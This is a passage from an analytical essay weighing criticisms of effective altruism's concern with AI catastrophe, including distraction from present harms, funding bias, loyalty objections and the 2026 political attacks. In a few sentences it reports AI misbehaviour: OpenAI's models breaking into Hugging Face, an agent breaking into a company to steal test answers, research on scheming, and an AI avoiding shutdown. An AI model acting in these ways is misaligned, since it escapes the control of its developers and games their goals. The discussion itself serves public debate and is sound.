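3. So the harms AI does now get less than they otherwise would.
4. Those harms are certain, while catastrophe is speculative.
5. So people should talk less about catastrophe and do more about present harms.

### From Gebru to AlgorithmWatch

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, is probably the best-known person to make the charge. In November 2022, she argued in Wired that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the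 letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected that it dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that the letter, by encouraging people to think of chatbots as minds, could lead them to hold the machines responsible instead of the companies that built them.

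Gebru and Émile Torres trace the interest in catastrophe to a family of ideologies they named TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an early organised form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass us), cosmism (which adds the settlement and re-engineering of space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public event, Torres says they needed an acronym because the same people kept turning up in several of these movements, and listing every membership had made their paper unmanageable.

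Gebru argued at the event that such ideas suit billionaires. Elon Musk faced a large racial discrimination case over the treatment of his workers, and an ideology in which he must save humanity makes discrimination in a factory look minor. Torres quoted Bostrom, who had called the worst disasters of the last century "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

That remark is good evidence that at least one leading longtermist has treated enormous suffering as minor by comparison. The acronym itself adds less, because by Torres's own account it covers both "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and accelerationists, who think that unlikely. For a charge about talk of catastrophe, this difference matters more than most of what the two groups share. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, also traces the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century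 eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the usual reply that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed.

The charge reached a wider audience in 2023, when the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main worries in it. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, add that catastrophe "sells too well", because anything short of human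 annihilation looks trivial beside it. Thorstad, who has other reasons to doubt the case for putting existential risk first, has also argued that doing so threatens to distract from present harms.

AlgorithmWatch takes a more moderate position. Its researchers Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025) that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to making AGI the sole focus and to a way of calculating that, in their view, will always put extinction ahead of everything else.

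### Do frightening headlines change what people worry about?

If talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

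One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The June study asked about all three.

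The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though that June rise could easily be due to chance.

One result from May was consistent with the charge. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They looked for the same drop in June, with more participants, and didn't find it. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

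This is good evidence that an ordinary reader can hear about extinction and still care about bias, but it is not much evidence about the effect of reading such headlines for years. On a rating scale, people can also report more worry about everything at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend more on everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

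### Coverage, money and laws

News coverage might reveal a distraction that surveys would miss. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. It used GPT-4o to list the harms of AI that each article reported, which produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Risks to society came up most often, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks.

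A count like this gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story about extinction, and paywalls kept most of the articles out of the sample. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of doomsday has pushed other harms out of the news. The critics have a better case about the environment, which journalists did neglect, but there is no sign that attention to existential risk was the reason.

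Loi and colleagues instead cite funding, particularly Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research. Funding for AI safety has grown a lot since they wrote, but a large budget for one cause doesn't show that another has lost anything. They give no figure for what AI ethics receives, or for what it would receive if nobody worried about catastrophe.

Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors who might never have funded AI ethics. Coefficient Giving's other large causes include global health and farmed animals, so those are the causes most likely to lose money when it gives more to AI. In 2025 it gave about three times as much to long-term and existential risk as to global health and development. Critics who say that talk of catastrophe takes resources from people who are suffering now would therefore have a stronger case if they focused on global health problems such as malaria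 rather than on biased software.

The competition is more direct inside AI companies, where research on both kinds of harm may have to share a budget. Loi and colleagues looked at Anthropic's and OpenAI's job listings on 29 August 2025. They accept that both companies should test whether their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Beyond that, they saw substantial hiring for more speculative dangers and fewer research posts on AI's effects on society. This is the right kind of evidence, but one day's listings are weak evidence, and somebody should collect more. Companies also deal with present harms through lawyers and moderators, who would not appear under "research".

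Swoboda and colleagues cite government actions that count against the charge of distraction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution.

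These examples show that politicians could attend to present harms while people around them talked about extinction. They are much weaker evidence of what politicians would otherwise have done. Loi and colleagues mention a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Such access matters, but it does not show that the senators neglected anything as a result.

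Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they concede there may be some distraction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru attacked. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew while worry about catastrophe was rising. However, interest in all AI topics grew after the release of ChatGPT, so AI ethics might have grown faster without competition from talk of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues also find no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI. That seems too generous, since founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave fear of what careless developers might do as one of their reasons for starting the companies.

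### How likely does a disaster have to be?

Guarding against a speculative catastrophe can make sense even when present harms are certain. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and few think they should wait for signs of a fire before buying insurance.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, his reply to the Nature editorial, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) relies on this kind of reasoning. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the smaller its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that the seals the company supplied for the booster rockets could fail in cold weather. NASA officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed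 for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests that the safety standard for a danger to everyone alive should be at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction is 38,000 times higher than that, though it is hard to say what counts as one flight for AI.

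Price also thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on anyone who dismisses a warning about extinction, who needs very strong evidence that it is wrong. The reasoning is the same as in an emergency room, which treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is so much worse. Price doubts that Nature's editors had such evidence.

Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in this debate are personal judgements about something unprecedented, and that treating them like the odds of a coin toss gives them a false precision. They are right about the precision, but a danger isn't safe to ignore just because we decline to put a number on it. The engineers at Thiokol had no large trials to rely on either, as Price points out, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgements.

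Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues convincingly against the view that nobody should work on catastrophe. He says less about how much of the available effort it should get. Even if some people should work on catastrophe, present harms may still need most of the effort. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices. He recommends that one community deal with both kinds of risk, which is sensible but doesn't settle how to divide the effort between them.

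The word "speculative" also fits less well than it did in 2023, because OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face. The step from there to human extinction is still speculative, but at least some of what AI safety researchers study has now happened to a real company.

### Shared causes and competing remedies

Many people answer the charge by arguing that present and catastrophic harms have the same causes. A hiring program may learn to prefer men because its developers told it to copy a company's past decisions. An AI agent that breaks into a company to steal the answers to a test is also pursuing what its developers rewarded instead of what they wanted. In both cases, competition gives developers a reason to hurry, and outsiders often can't see enough to catch the mistake.

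Bristow and colleagues find a lot of common ground between people who focus on AI catastrophe and people who focus on present harm. People in both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and support many of the same policies. They also worry that flaws built into AI now will be difficult to remove later. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that fixing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

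The research literature partly supports this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work on transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

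Critics reply that catastrophic risk and present harm need different remedies in practice, and SB 1047 is a fair example. Newsom objected partly because the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. A program that ranks job applicants or looks for benefit fraud can be quite small, so a law that applies only to the largest models does nothing for the people such a program treats unfairly. This is a gap more than a conflict, since California could pass a second law for small models. But legislators have limited time, and months of argument over a bill that ends in a veto use up much of it.

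On other remedies, the two concerns do conflict. Gebru and colleagues want the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures. Someone who fears that terrorists or a hostile government will copy a dangerous model has a reason to keep some of that secret. Licensing only a few companies to train the most powerful systems might make those systems easier to control, but it would add to the concentration of power that Gebru and colleagues complain about. In a milder case that Swoboda and colleagues mention, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but look ineffective to someone concerned with extinction.

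Loi and colleagues think the problem extends beyond any particular law. They grant that work on near-term accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they argue that "one framework is designed to override the other", because a longtermist who multiplies even a 1% risk by all future generations will get a number that no present injustice can match. The two sides can therefore cooperate only until they want different things.

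That is a fair description of anyone who decides every question by the expected value of the far future. MacAskill's remark in 2012 that existential risk leaves poverty relief "dwarfed" suggests that the worry has some basis. The description is much less true of someone who counts only people alive today, since a present harm that is large and easy to fix can then take priority. Loi and colleagues would probably still object, because they don't think benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of someone's rights.

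They also suspect that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. For instance, human rights abuses might weaken democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against any large threat. They admit that this bias needs more research. If they are right, some work on present harms should rank higher even by longtermist standards. 80,000 Hours has moved somewhat in this direction by ranking AI-enabled power grabs second.

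### If the charge is true

If every dollar for AI safety came out of work on present harms, the people suffering those harms would have a real grievance. Effective altruists say they care about all the effects of what they do, so they would have to subtract that loss from the good they expect AI safety to achieve, and some projects might then do more harm than good. But the loss would not be evidence that people are any less likely to lose control of AI.

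The loss would also depend on the kind of work. A researcher developing a test for deceptive models takes up hardly any public attention, but a campaigner telling legislators that only extinction matters may take up a lot. As far as attention goes, the charge is a stronger reason to change how people talk about AI than to give up the research.

Campaigners might not lose much by talking less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. But a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction, and talks about jobs because that persuades people, would invite the charge of bait and switch that critics already make against the movement.

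## The objection from loyalty to family and country

While critics on the left say effective altruists overlook people who are suffering now, critics on the American right, including the president's officials, complained in 2026 that effective altruists overlook Americans. The right's main philosophical objection is to impartiality, the idea that a stranger's welfare counts as much as that of one's own child or fellow citizen.

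### How impartial does anyone have to be?

In its strong form, impartiality means that nobody is ever justified in favouring the people they love. The English philosopher William Godwin came close to this view in 1793. He imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or Fénelon's chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's mother.

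Few people agree with him. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to prefer her, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many".

Weak impartiality requires much less. It holds only that strangers count for something and that money given to help them should go where it helps most. A mother who accepts this can still spend far more on her daughter than on anyone else.

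Singer's principle is more demanding than that, but he doesn't go as far as Godwin. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), he asks people to prevent suffering when they can do so without "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". This doesn't require a parent to sacrifice a daughter's life for a stranger's, since the two are comparable, but it does require giving up her third pair of trainers if that would save the stranger.

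Some philosophers have defended limited impartiality. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own concerns extra weight, up to a point. If that weight is 100, a father may save his daughter instead of 99 strangers, but he may not let a stranger die to buy her a better bicycle. Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that even impartial people have reason to want special duties between citizens. People generally do better if each state looks after its own citizens, just as swimmers are safer if each beach has its own lifeguard. But a lifeguard should still help when someone is drowning off the next beach and nobody is on duty there.

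EA's formal definition gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight, which sounds like the strong form. Chappell's version, in which EA is one project in a well-rounded life, requires only the weak form, though some members may not keep to the weak form in practice. Persuasion's *The Problem With Effective Altruism* retells a story about one of the movement's most vocal advocates, who borrowed a classmate's toaster when they were graduate students at Oxford. Months later she found it in his kitchen, covered in mould. He explained that he had not returned it because he "ran the numbers". The story is second-hand and may have been embellished, but it illustrates what many people dislike about the movement, since someone who calculates whether to return a toaster might also calculate whether to visit his mother.

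### A catastrophe would kill Americans too

An American who pays for bednets in Malawi does almost nothing for her own family or country, so the case for bednets depends on caring about foreigners. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on that, because an AI that killed everyone would kill her family and neighbours too.

On the illustrative figures used earlier, one extra AI safety worker saves about 2,700 lives. Someone who cared only about the 340 million or so people in the United States would put them into the same formula in place of the world's population:

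340 million × 10% × 1% ÷ 3,000 ≈ 113 lives

This number is much smaller, but the value of the alternatives falls even more sharply. American health services spend over $1 million to save a life, so $100,000 saves at most a tenth of an American. If only Americans count, the extra AI worker does over 1,000 times as much good as spending $100,000 on American health care. If everyone counts equally, the worker does about 80 times as much good as giving the same sum to a malaria charity.

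Caring only about one's own country weakens the case for bednets far more than the case for AI safety, even though there are probably cheaper ways to save American lives than through hospitals and all the figures for AI are guesses.

A person who cares only about their family has little moral reason to make a career of AI safety. One extra worker reduces the risk by about one chance in three million, and a mother could probably protect her children better by driving more carefully. She would still have good reason to want her government to deal with the danger, since her share of the cost would be small. The moral case for a career in AI safety therefore requires weak impartiality, a concern that extends beyond the family but could stop at the national border.

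The longtermist version is more demanding, because most of the people it covers do not exist yet. Conservatives have some precedent for caring about such people. Edmund Burke, whom many of them regard as a founder of their tradition, described society in 1790 as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. But Burke was thinking of people who would inherit a particular country and its customs, not of the largest possible number of happy lives.

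### The attacks of 2026

The essay "Misanthropic Altruism" first appeared in Compact magazine, and Pirate Wires republished it on 30 July. It says that your daughter's smile matters more to you than a distant stranger's, and that effective altruists treat this preference as an evolutionary defect because they believe every sentient being, in every place and time, has the same moral claim on us. The essay concludes that the movement can't see what makes a civilisation worth preserving, and that its utopia would mean "dissolving America in the name of humanity".

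This objection is fair to Godwin but much less fair to someone who gives away a tenth of her income and spends most of the rest on her family. Extending it from the daughter to America also requires a further argument, since most of a person's fellow citizens are strangers too. People may well have special duties to those who share their laws and institutions, but those duties need a different defence from a parent's love for a child.

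The government's quarrel with EA began over a military contract. In February Anthropic wanted two exceptions to the military's use of its model Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and for the mass surveillance of Americans, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Months of negotiation failed, and on 27 February Hegseth, who runs what the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". *Department of War*, a post on the movement's forum, reproduces his statement.

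Hegseth then said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump announced a government-wide ban on its products, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* calls legally dubious. Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth alongside statements from September, which makes his words look like part of the later campaign, but he wrote them more than six months earlier.

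Hegseth reasonably questioned whether a private company should be able to limit what an elected government's army does. But companies can normally refuse a contract whose terms they dislike, and the government can buy from someone else. It is also odd to accuse a company of disloyalty to Americans for refusing to help with mass surveillance of them.

The September attacks had a different cause. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning, and Dario Amodei had published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down together, which Musk and Altman endorsed. Trump replied with a series of posts on Monday 14 September. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" early that week. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that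 EA and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Two days after Trump's posts, an account linked to the department declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*.

The following week a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the memo charges that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also accuses effective altruists of preferring possible machine minds to Americans, and names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network.

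Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, argued these complaints more fully in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He says effective altruists see no reason to put one country, or even one species, ahead of others, or to value our own children above countless later generations. He compares those who warn of doom to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply.

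### China, regulation and the "hoax"

Trump's own reasons have little to do with moral philosophy. He thinks both the danger from AI and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia are hoaxes. "The robots will not be taking over," he told a technology conference. He argues that America is ahead of China and that any slowdown would waste its lead. He also asks why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

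His adviser David Sacks describes a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations, some linked to EA, whose demands for regulation could make the country less competitive. Nolan and Forlini add that the administration fears a slowdown would bring down the stock market, which AI companies have helped drive up.

Competition with China is the best of these reasons. If America slowed down alone, China might catch up, and a patriot could reasonably fear that more than an AI accident. But this is a disagreement about which danger is greater, and someone who cares only about Americans still has to compare the two. A 10% chance that AI will kill everyone would be a serious danger to Americans whichever country develops it first. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down would be a mistake even for someone who cares about everyone equally.

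Loyalty to America does not settle the matter, because Trump's conclusion depends on his claim that there is no real danger. He has given no argument for that claim as strong as the evidence from the Hugging Face break-in. An agreement that slowed both countries might also preserve America's lead, though compliance would be hard to verify. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

### A movement judged by its loudest members

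In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) replies that the government and the press are judging the movement by a loud minority. Olvera became interested in the movement's ideas while she was a diplomat in West Africa, and she went to its 2017 conference. She lists what it has paid for since, including the final trial of a malaria vaccine, work to remove lead from paint, and early support for campaigns to build more housing in American cities.

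Olvera says most of the people she knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity and computer chips. Some of them try to prevent people from evading export controls, which is hard to describe as putting foreigners first. Only one wing of the movement thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. She suspects that many people in that wing privately think the chance is lower and express certainty to make others act, which much of the movement finds dishonest.

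Her account rests mainly on people she knows, but it fits the surveys, in which typical expert estimates are far below 50%. It rebuts the charge that effective altruists are all doomers. It doesn't show that only a minority of them are concerned about AI, since 80,000 Hours ranks AI first and the movement's largest funder spends more on it than on anything else. Her list also wouldn't satisfy the memo's author. Vaccines and lead-free paint mostly help children in poor countries, so someone who thinks American money should stay in America would count them as further evidence against effective altruism. The better answer to that person is the weak form of impartiality, under which Americans may look after one another first but should still give something to a child who will otherwise die.

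### What the public told pollsters

The movement has perhaps ten thousand members, so discrediting it does little to answer everyone else who worries about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Public First, a London polling firm (not the American campaign group Public First Action), conducted the poll online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September.

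The 63% is therefore the share of people who chose one of the top three answers, not the probability that the public assigns to doom. One person may take "moderate" to mean 5% and another 40%, and "could destroy" is a weaker claim than "will destroy".

The worry crosses party lines, with 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's seeing at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 44% of Trump's voters wanted to pause AI development, while 40% wanted to continue it for its benefits. Only 26% of all respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

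Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign. The Politico poll can't show this, because Trump's posts began on the poll's second day. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. That poll came after the attacks, but people can be concerned without seeing a moderate risk, so comparing the two results doesn't reveal a trend.

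YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives comparable figures for liberals and conservatives. The share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Attacking EA as a left-wing cause might stop that worry from spreading among conservatives, but persuading the 44% who already have it would take much more. Republicans may not lose much support by trying. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI.

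### The same elite, different victims

Left-wing magazines also attacked the movement that autumn, without taking Trump's side. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, considers the movement's fear of AI far from its worst excess. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

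Both sides see a small, wealthy group imposing its values on everyone else. Sankar's complaint about a vanguard is close to Blunt's about unaccountable donors. But the memo's author thinks this elite neglects American families in favour of foreigners, while Crary thinks it neglects oppressed people, many of them foreigners, in favour of the rich. More money for malaria would satisfy neither of them, because the memo's author would want it spent at home and Crary would still ask why the recipients are poor.

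The Compact essay "Misanthropic Altruism" and Crary both dislike the priority that longtermists give to people who don't yet exist. The essay describes our obligations as "situated and embodied", and Crary likewise denies that anyone can judge what matters from the point of view of the universe. Sierra Club's *Here's What's Wrong with Effective Altruism* makes a related environmentalist complaint, that a theory concerned only with suffering discounts relationships and the worth of a wetland or a species. But if we should judge from within our own attachments, we still have to decide which ones matter most. From this shared starting point, the Compact essay defends America, while Crary defends movements against capitalism and colonial injustice.

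## Which steps of the risk argument the criticisms reach

Many of the criticisms are about who pays the people who worry about AI, which transhumanists they learned from, and who finds their ideas flattering. None of this settles whether they are right, and rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a man who sells burglar alarms tells you that your back door is open, he has a motive to say so, but it is still worth checking the door.

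*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that AI safety fails to address anti-Blackness, partly by following Gebru and Torres in connecting the field's ideas to eugenics. Even if that history is right, a machine with a long-term goal would have just as much reason to avoid shutdown, no matter who first made the argument. The worry is also older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer.

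*Whose Safety?* makes a better complaint that doesn't depend on ancestry. AI companies write their own rules about which dangers will make them act, without consulting the public. Anyone who reads those rules can see that they leave out the harms the paper focuses on.

Nobody can inspect a future AI system, so most people have to rely on specialists' opinions about how it will behave. It is then fair to ask how the specialists formed those opinions.

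### When the origin of a belief matters

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief is unreliable because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. It works best when people would have held the belief whether or not it was true.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried that his choice of graduate school had determined what he believed. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him because he thought the two schools were equally good.

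In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) points out that upbringing and accident have shaped nearly everything we believe. If that were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to give up almost all of them. She uses a thought experiment to show what else is needed. You read data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find it convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants subliminal images that made them misread the data. You can't argue that pet therapy works and that you must therefore have been in the other half. You need a reason, independent of that belief, to trust your judgment.

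Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, adds that something may have corrected the bias. If a father thinks his son played best at a school music contest, we normally discount his opinion. We have less reason to do so if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students. Together, these points give a debunking argument three conditions:

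1. Something unconnected with the truth of a belief helped to produce it.
2. There is good reason to think this led people into error, and the reason doesn't assume that the belief is false.
3. Nothing we know of has corrected for the influence.

Even an argument that meets all three conditions only takes away support for a claim. For example, if you learn that you may have misread the data on pet therapy, you have no new reason to think pet therapy fails.

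People on every side of the AI debate make remarks that fall well short of this standard. In the arguments that *Why They Disagree* (2025) collected from public discussions, one speaker attributed fear of AI to male status anxiety and another compared it to religious belief. One could just as easily say that investors dismiss the danger because they own shares, or humanities professors because they dislike engineers.

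### How donors can bias a field without corrupting anyone

The suspicion about donors and social circles is more serious, because there is evidence of how the influence might work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that spreads and reinforces its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers in the field live with, work with and date one another. The article also quotes a critical paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the alarming studies and may be inclined to read too much into what models do.

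These people may all be honest. Ballantyne mentions a lawyer who looks for expert witnesses to support her side. Each expert may believe his own testimony, but a sensible juror won't be impressed that they all agree.

Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) shows how the same thing can happen to a whole field, using the example of drugs that steady the heartbeat. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so some doctors hoped these drugs would prevent heart attacks. A cautious group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, looked at whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks.

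Drug companies paid for research that used the quicker measure. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who had held his views before the companies hired him, kept his funding and helped shape how the field tested drugs. Researchers like him published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, until even researchers without industry funding used their measure. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

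Holman and Bruner think three conditions are enough to produce this effect: researchers start with different methods, the most productive ones gain influence, and a funder can choose whom to support. They tested this with a computer model of 20 researchers choosing between a treatment that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. Each researcher's method makes the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough, and researchers who run more trials train more successors. Everyone in the model reasons honestly from the evidence, but even a little company money makes the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment.

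AI safety appears to meet the three conditions. Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities of catastrophe from far below 1% to above 77%, so funders had a wide range of views to choose from. People who publish a lot gain influence, and three funders provide nearly nine-tenths of the field's funding. Unlike a drug company, which wants a particular answer because it is profitable, Coefficient Giving earns nothing if AI turns out to be dangerous. But a funder who sincerely believes in a danger may still prefer applicants who believe in it too.

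There is also a filter that favors optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This doesn't necessarily cancel out the opposite bias, but it makes it harder to argue that the whole industry has selected for fear.

Effective altruists who believe in AI catastrophe would probably have believed in it, to a considerable extent, whether or not it was true. The movement's early thinkers formed their views years before anyone had built a modern language model, so those views can't have depended on how such models behave. This is a good reason to give little weight to the number of AI safety researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. Someone who settled on 10% only because those researchers did should move towards the estimate she would have reached without them. That might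 be the 5% median from the large survey of AI researchers, or the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it would not be zero.

The debunking argument is much weaker against the claim that AI systems do things their developers never intended, because that claim now rests on observed behaviour. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which their developers had not intended and donors' preferences did not cause. The argument has more force against estimates of the chance of a takeover, which still depend mostly on judgement.

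Funders could reduce the bias by awarding some grants at random. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, found that this largely counteracted the company's influence in a model similar to Holman and Bruner's. In Holman and Bruner's own model, independent grants made the bias worse if they went to the most productive researchers, because the company had paid for some of that productivity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that AI safety researchers publish their materials as a rule, so that outsiders can challenge their results. Either reform would make agreement within the field better evidence.

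### What each criticism would overturn

Suppose that each of the main criticisms is correct. They would damage different parts of the case for putting AI first.

| Criticism | Step it attacks | What remains if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Standpoint:** EA advises people with money and ignores how they got it | Choice of remedy | The danger is the same, but some donors have debts to pay first, and collective action may do more than donations |
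| **Method:** adding up wellbeing impartially hides injustice | Value of the outcome, and its comparison with other problems | Eight billion people could still die, which is terrible without any adding up |
| **Donor power:** a few funders set priorities and answer to nobody | Choice of remedy, and trust in the messenger | The danger is the same, but public bodies should decide more of what to do about it |
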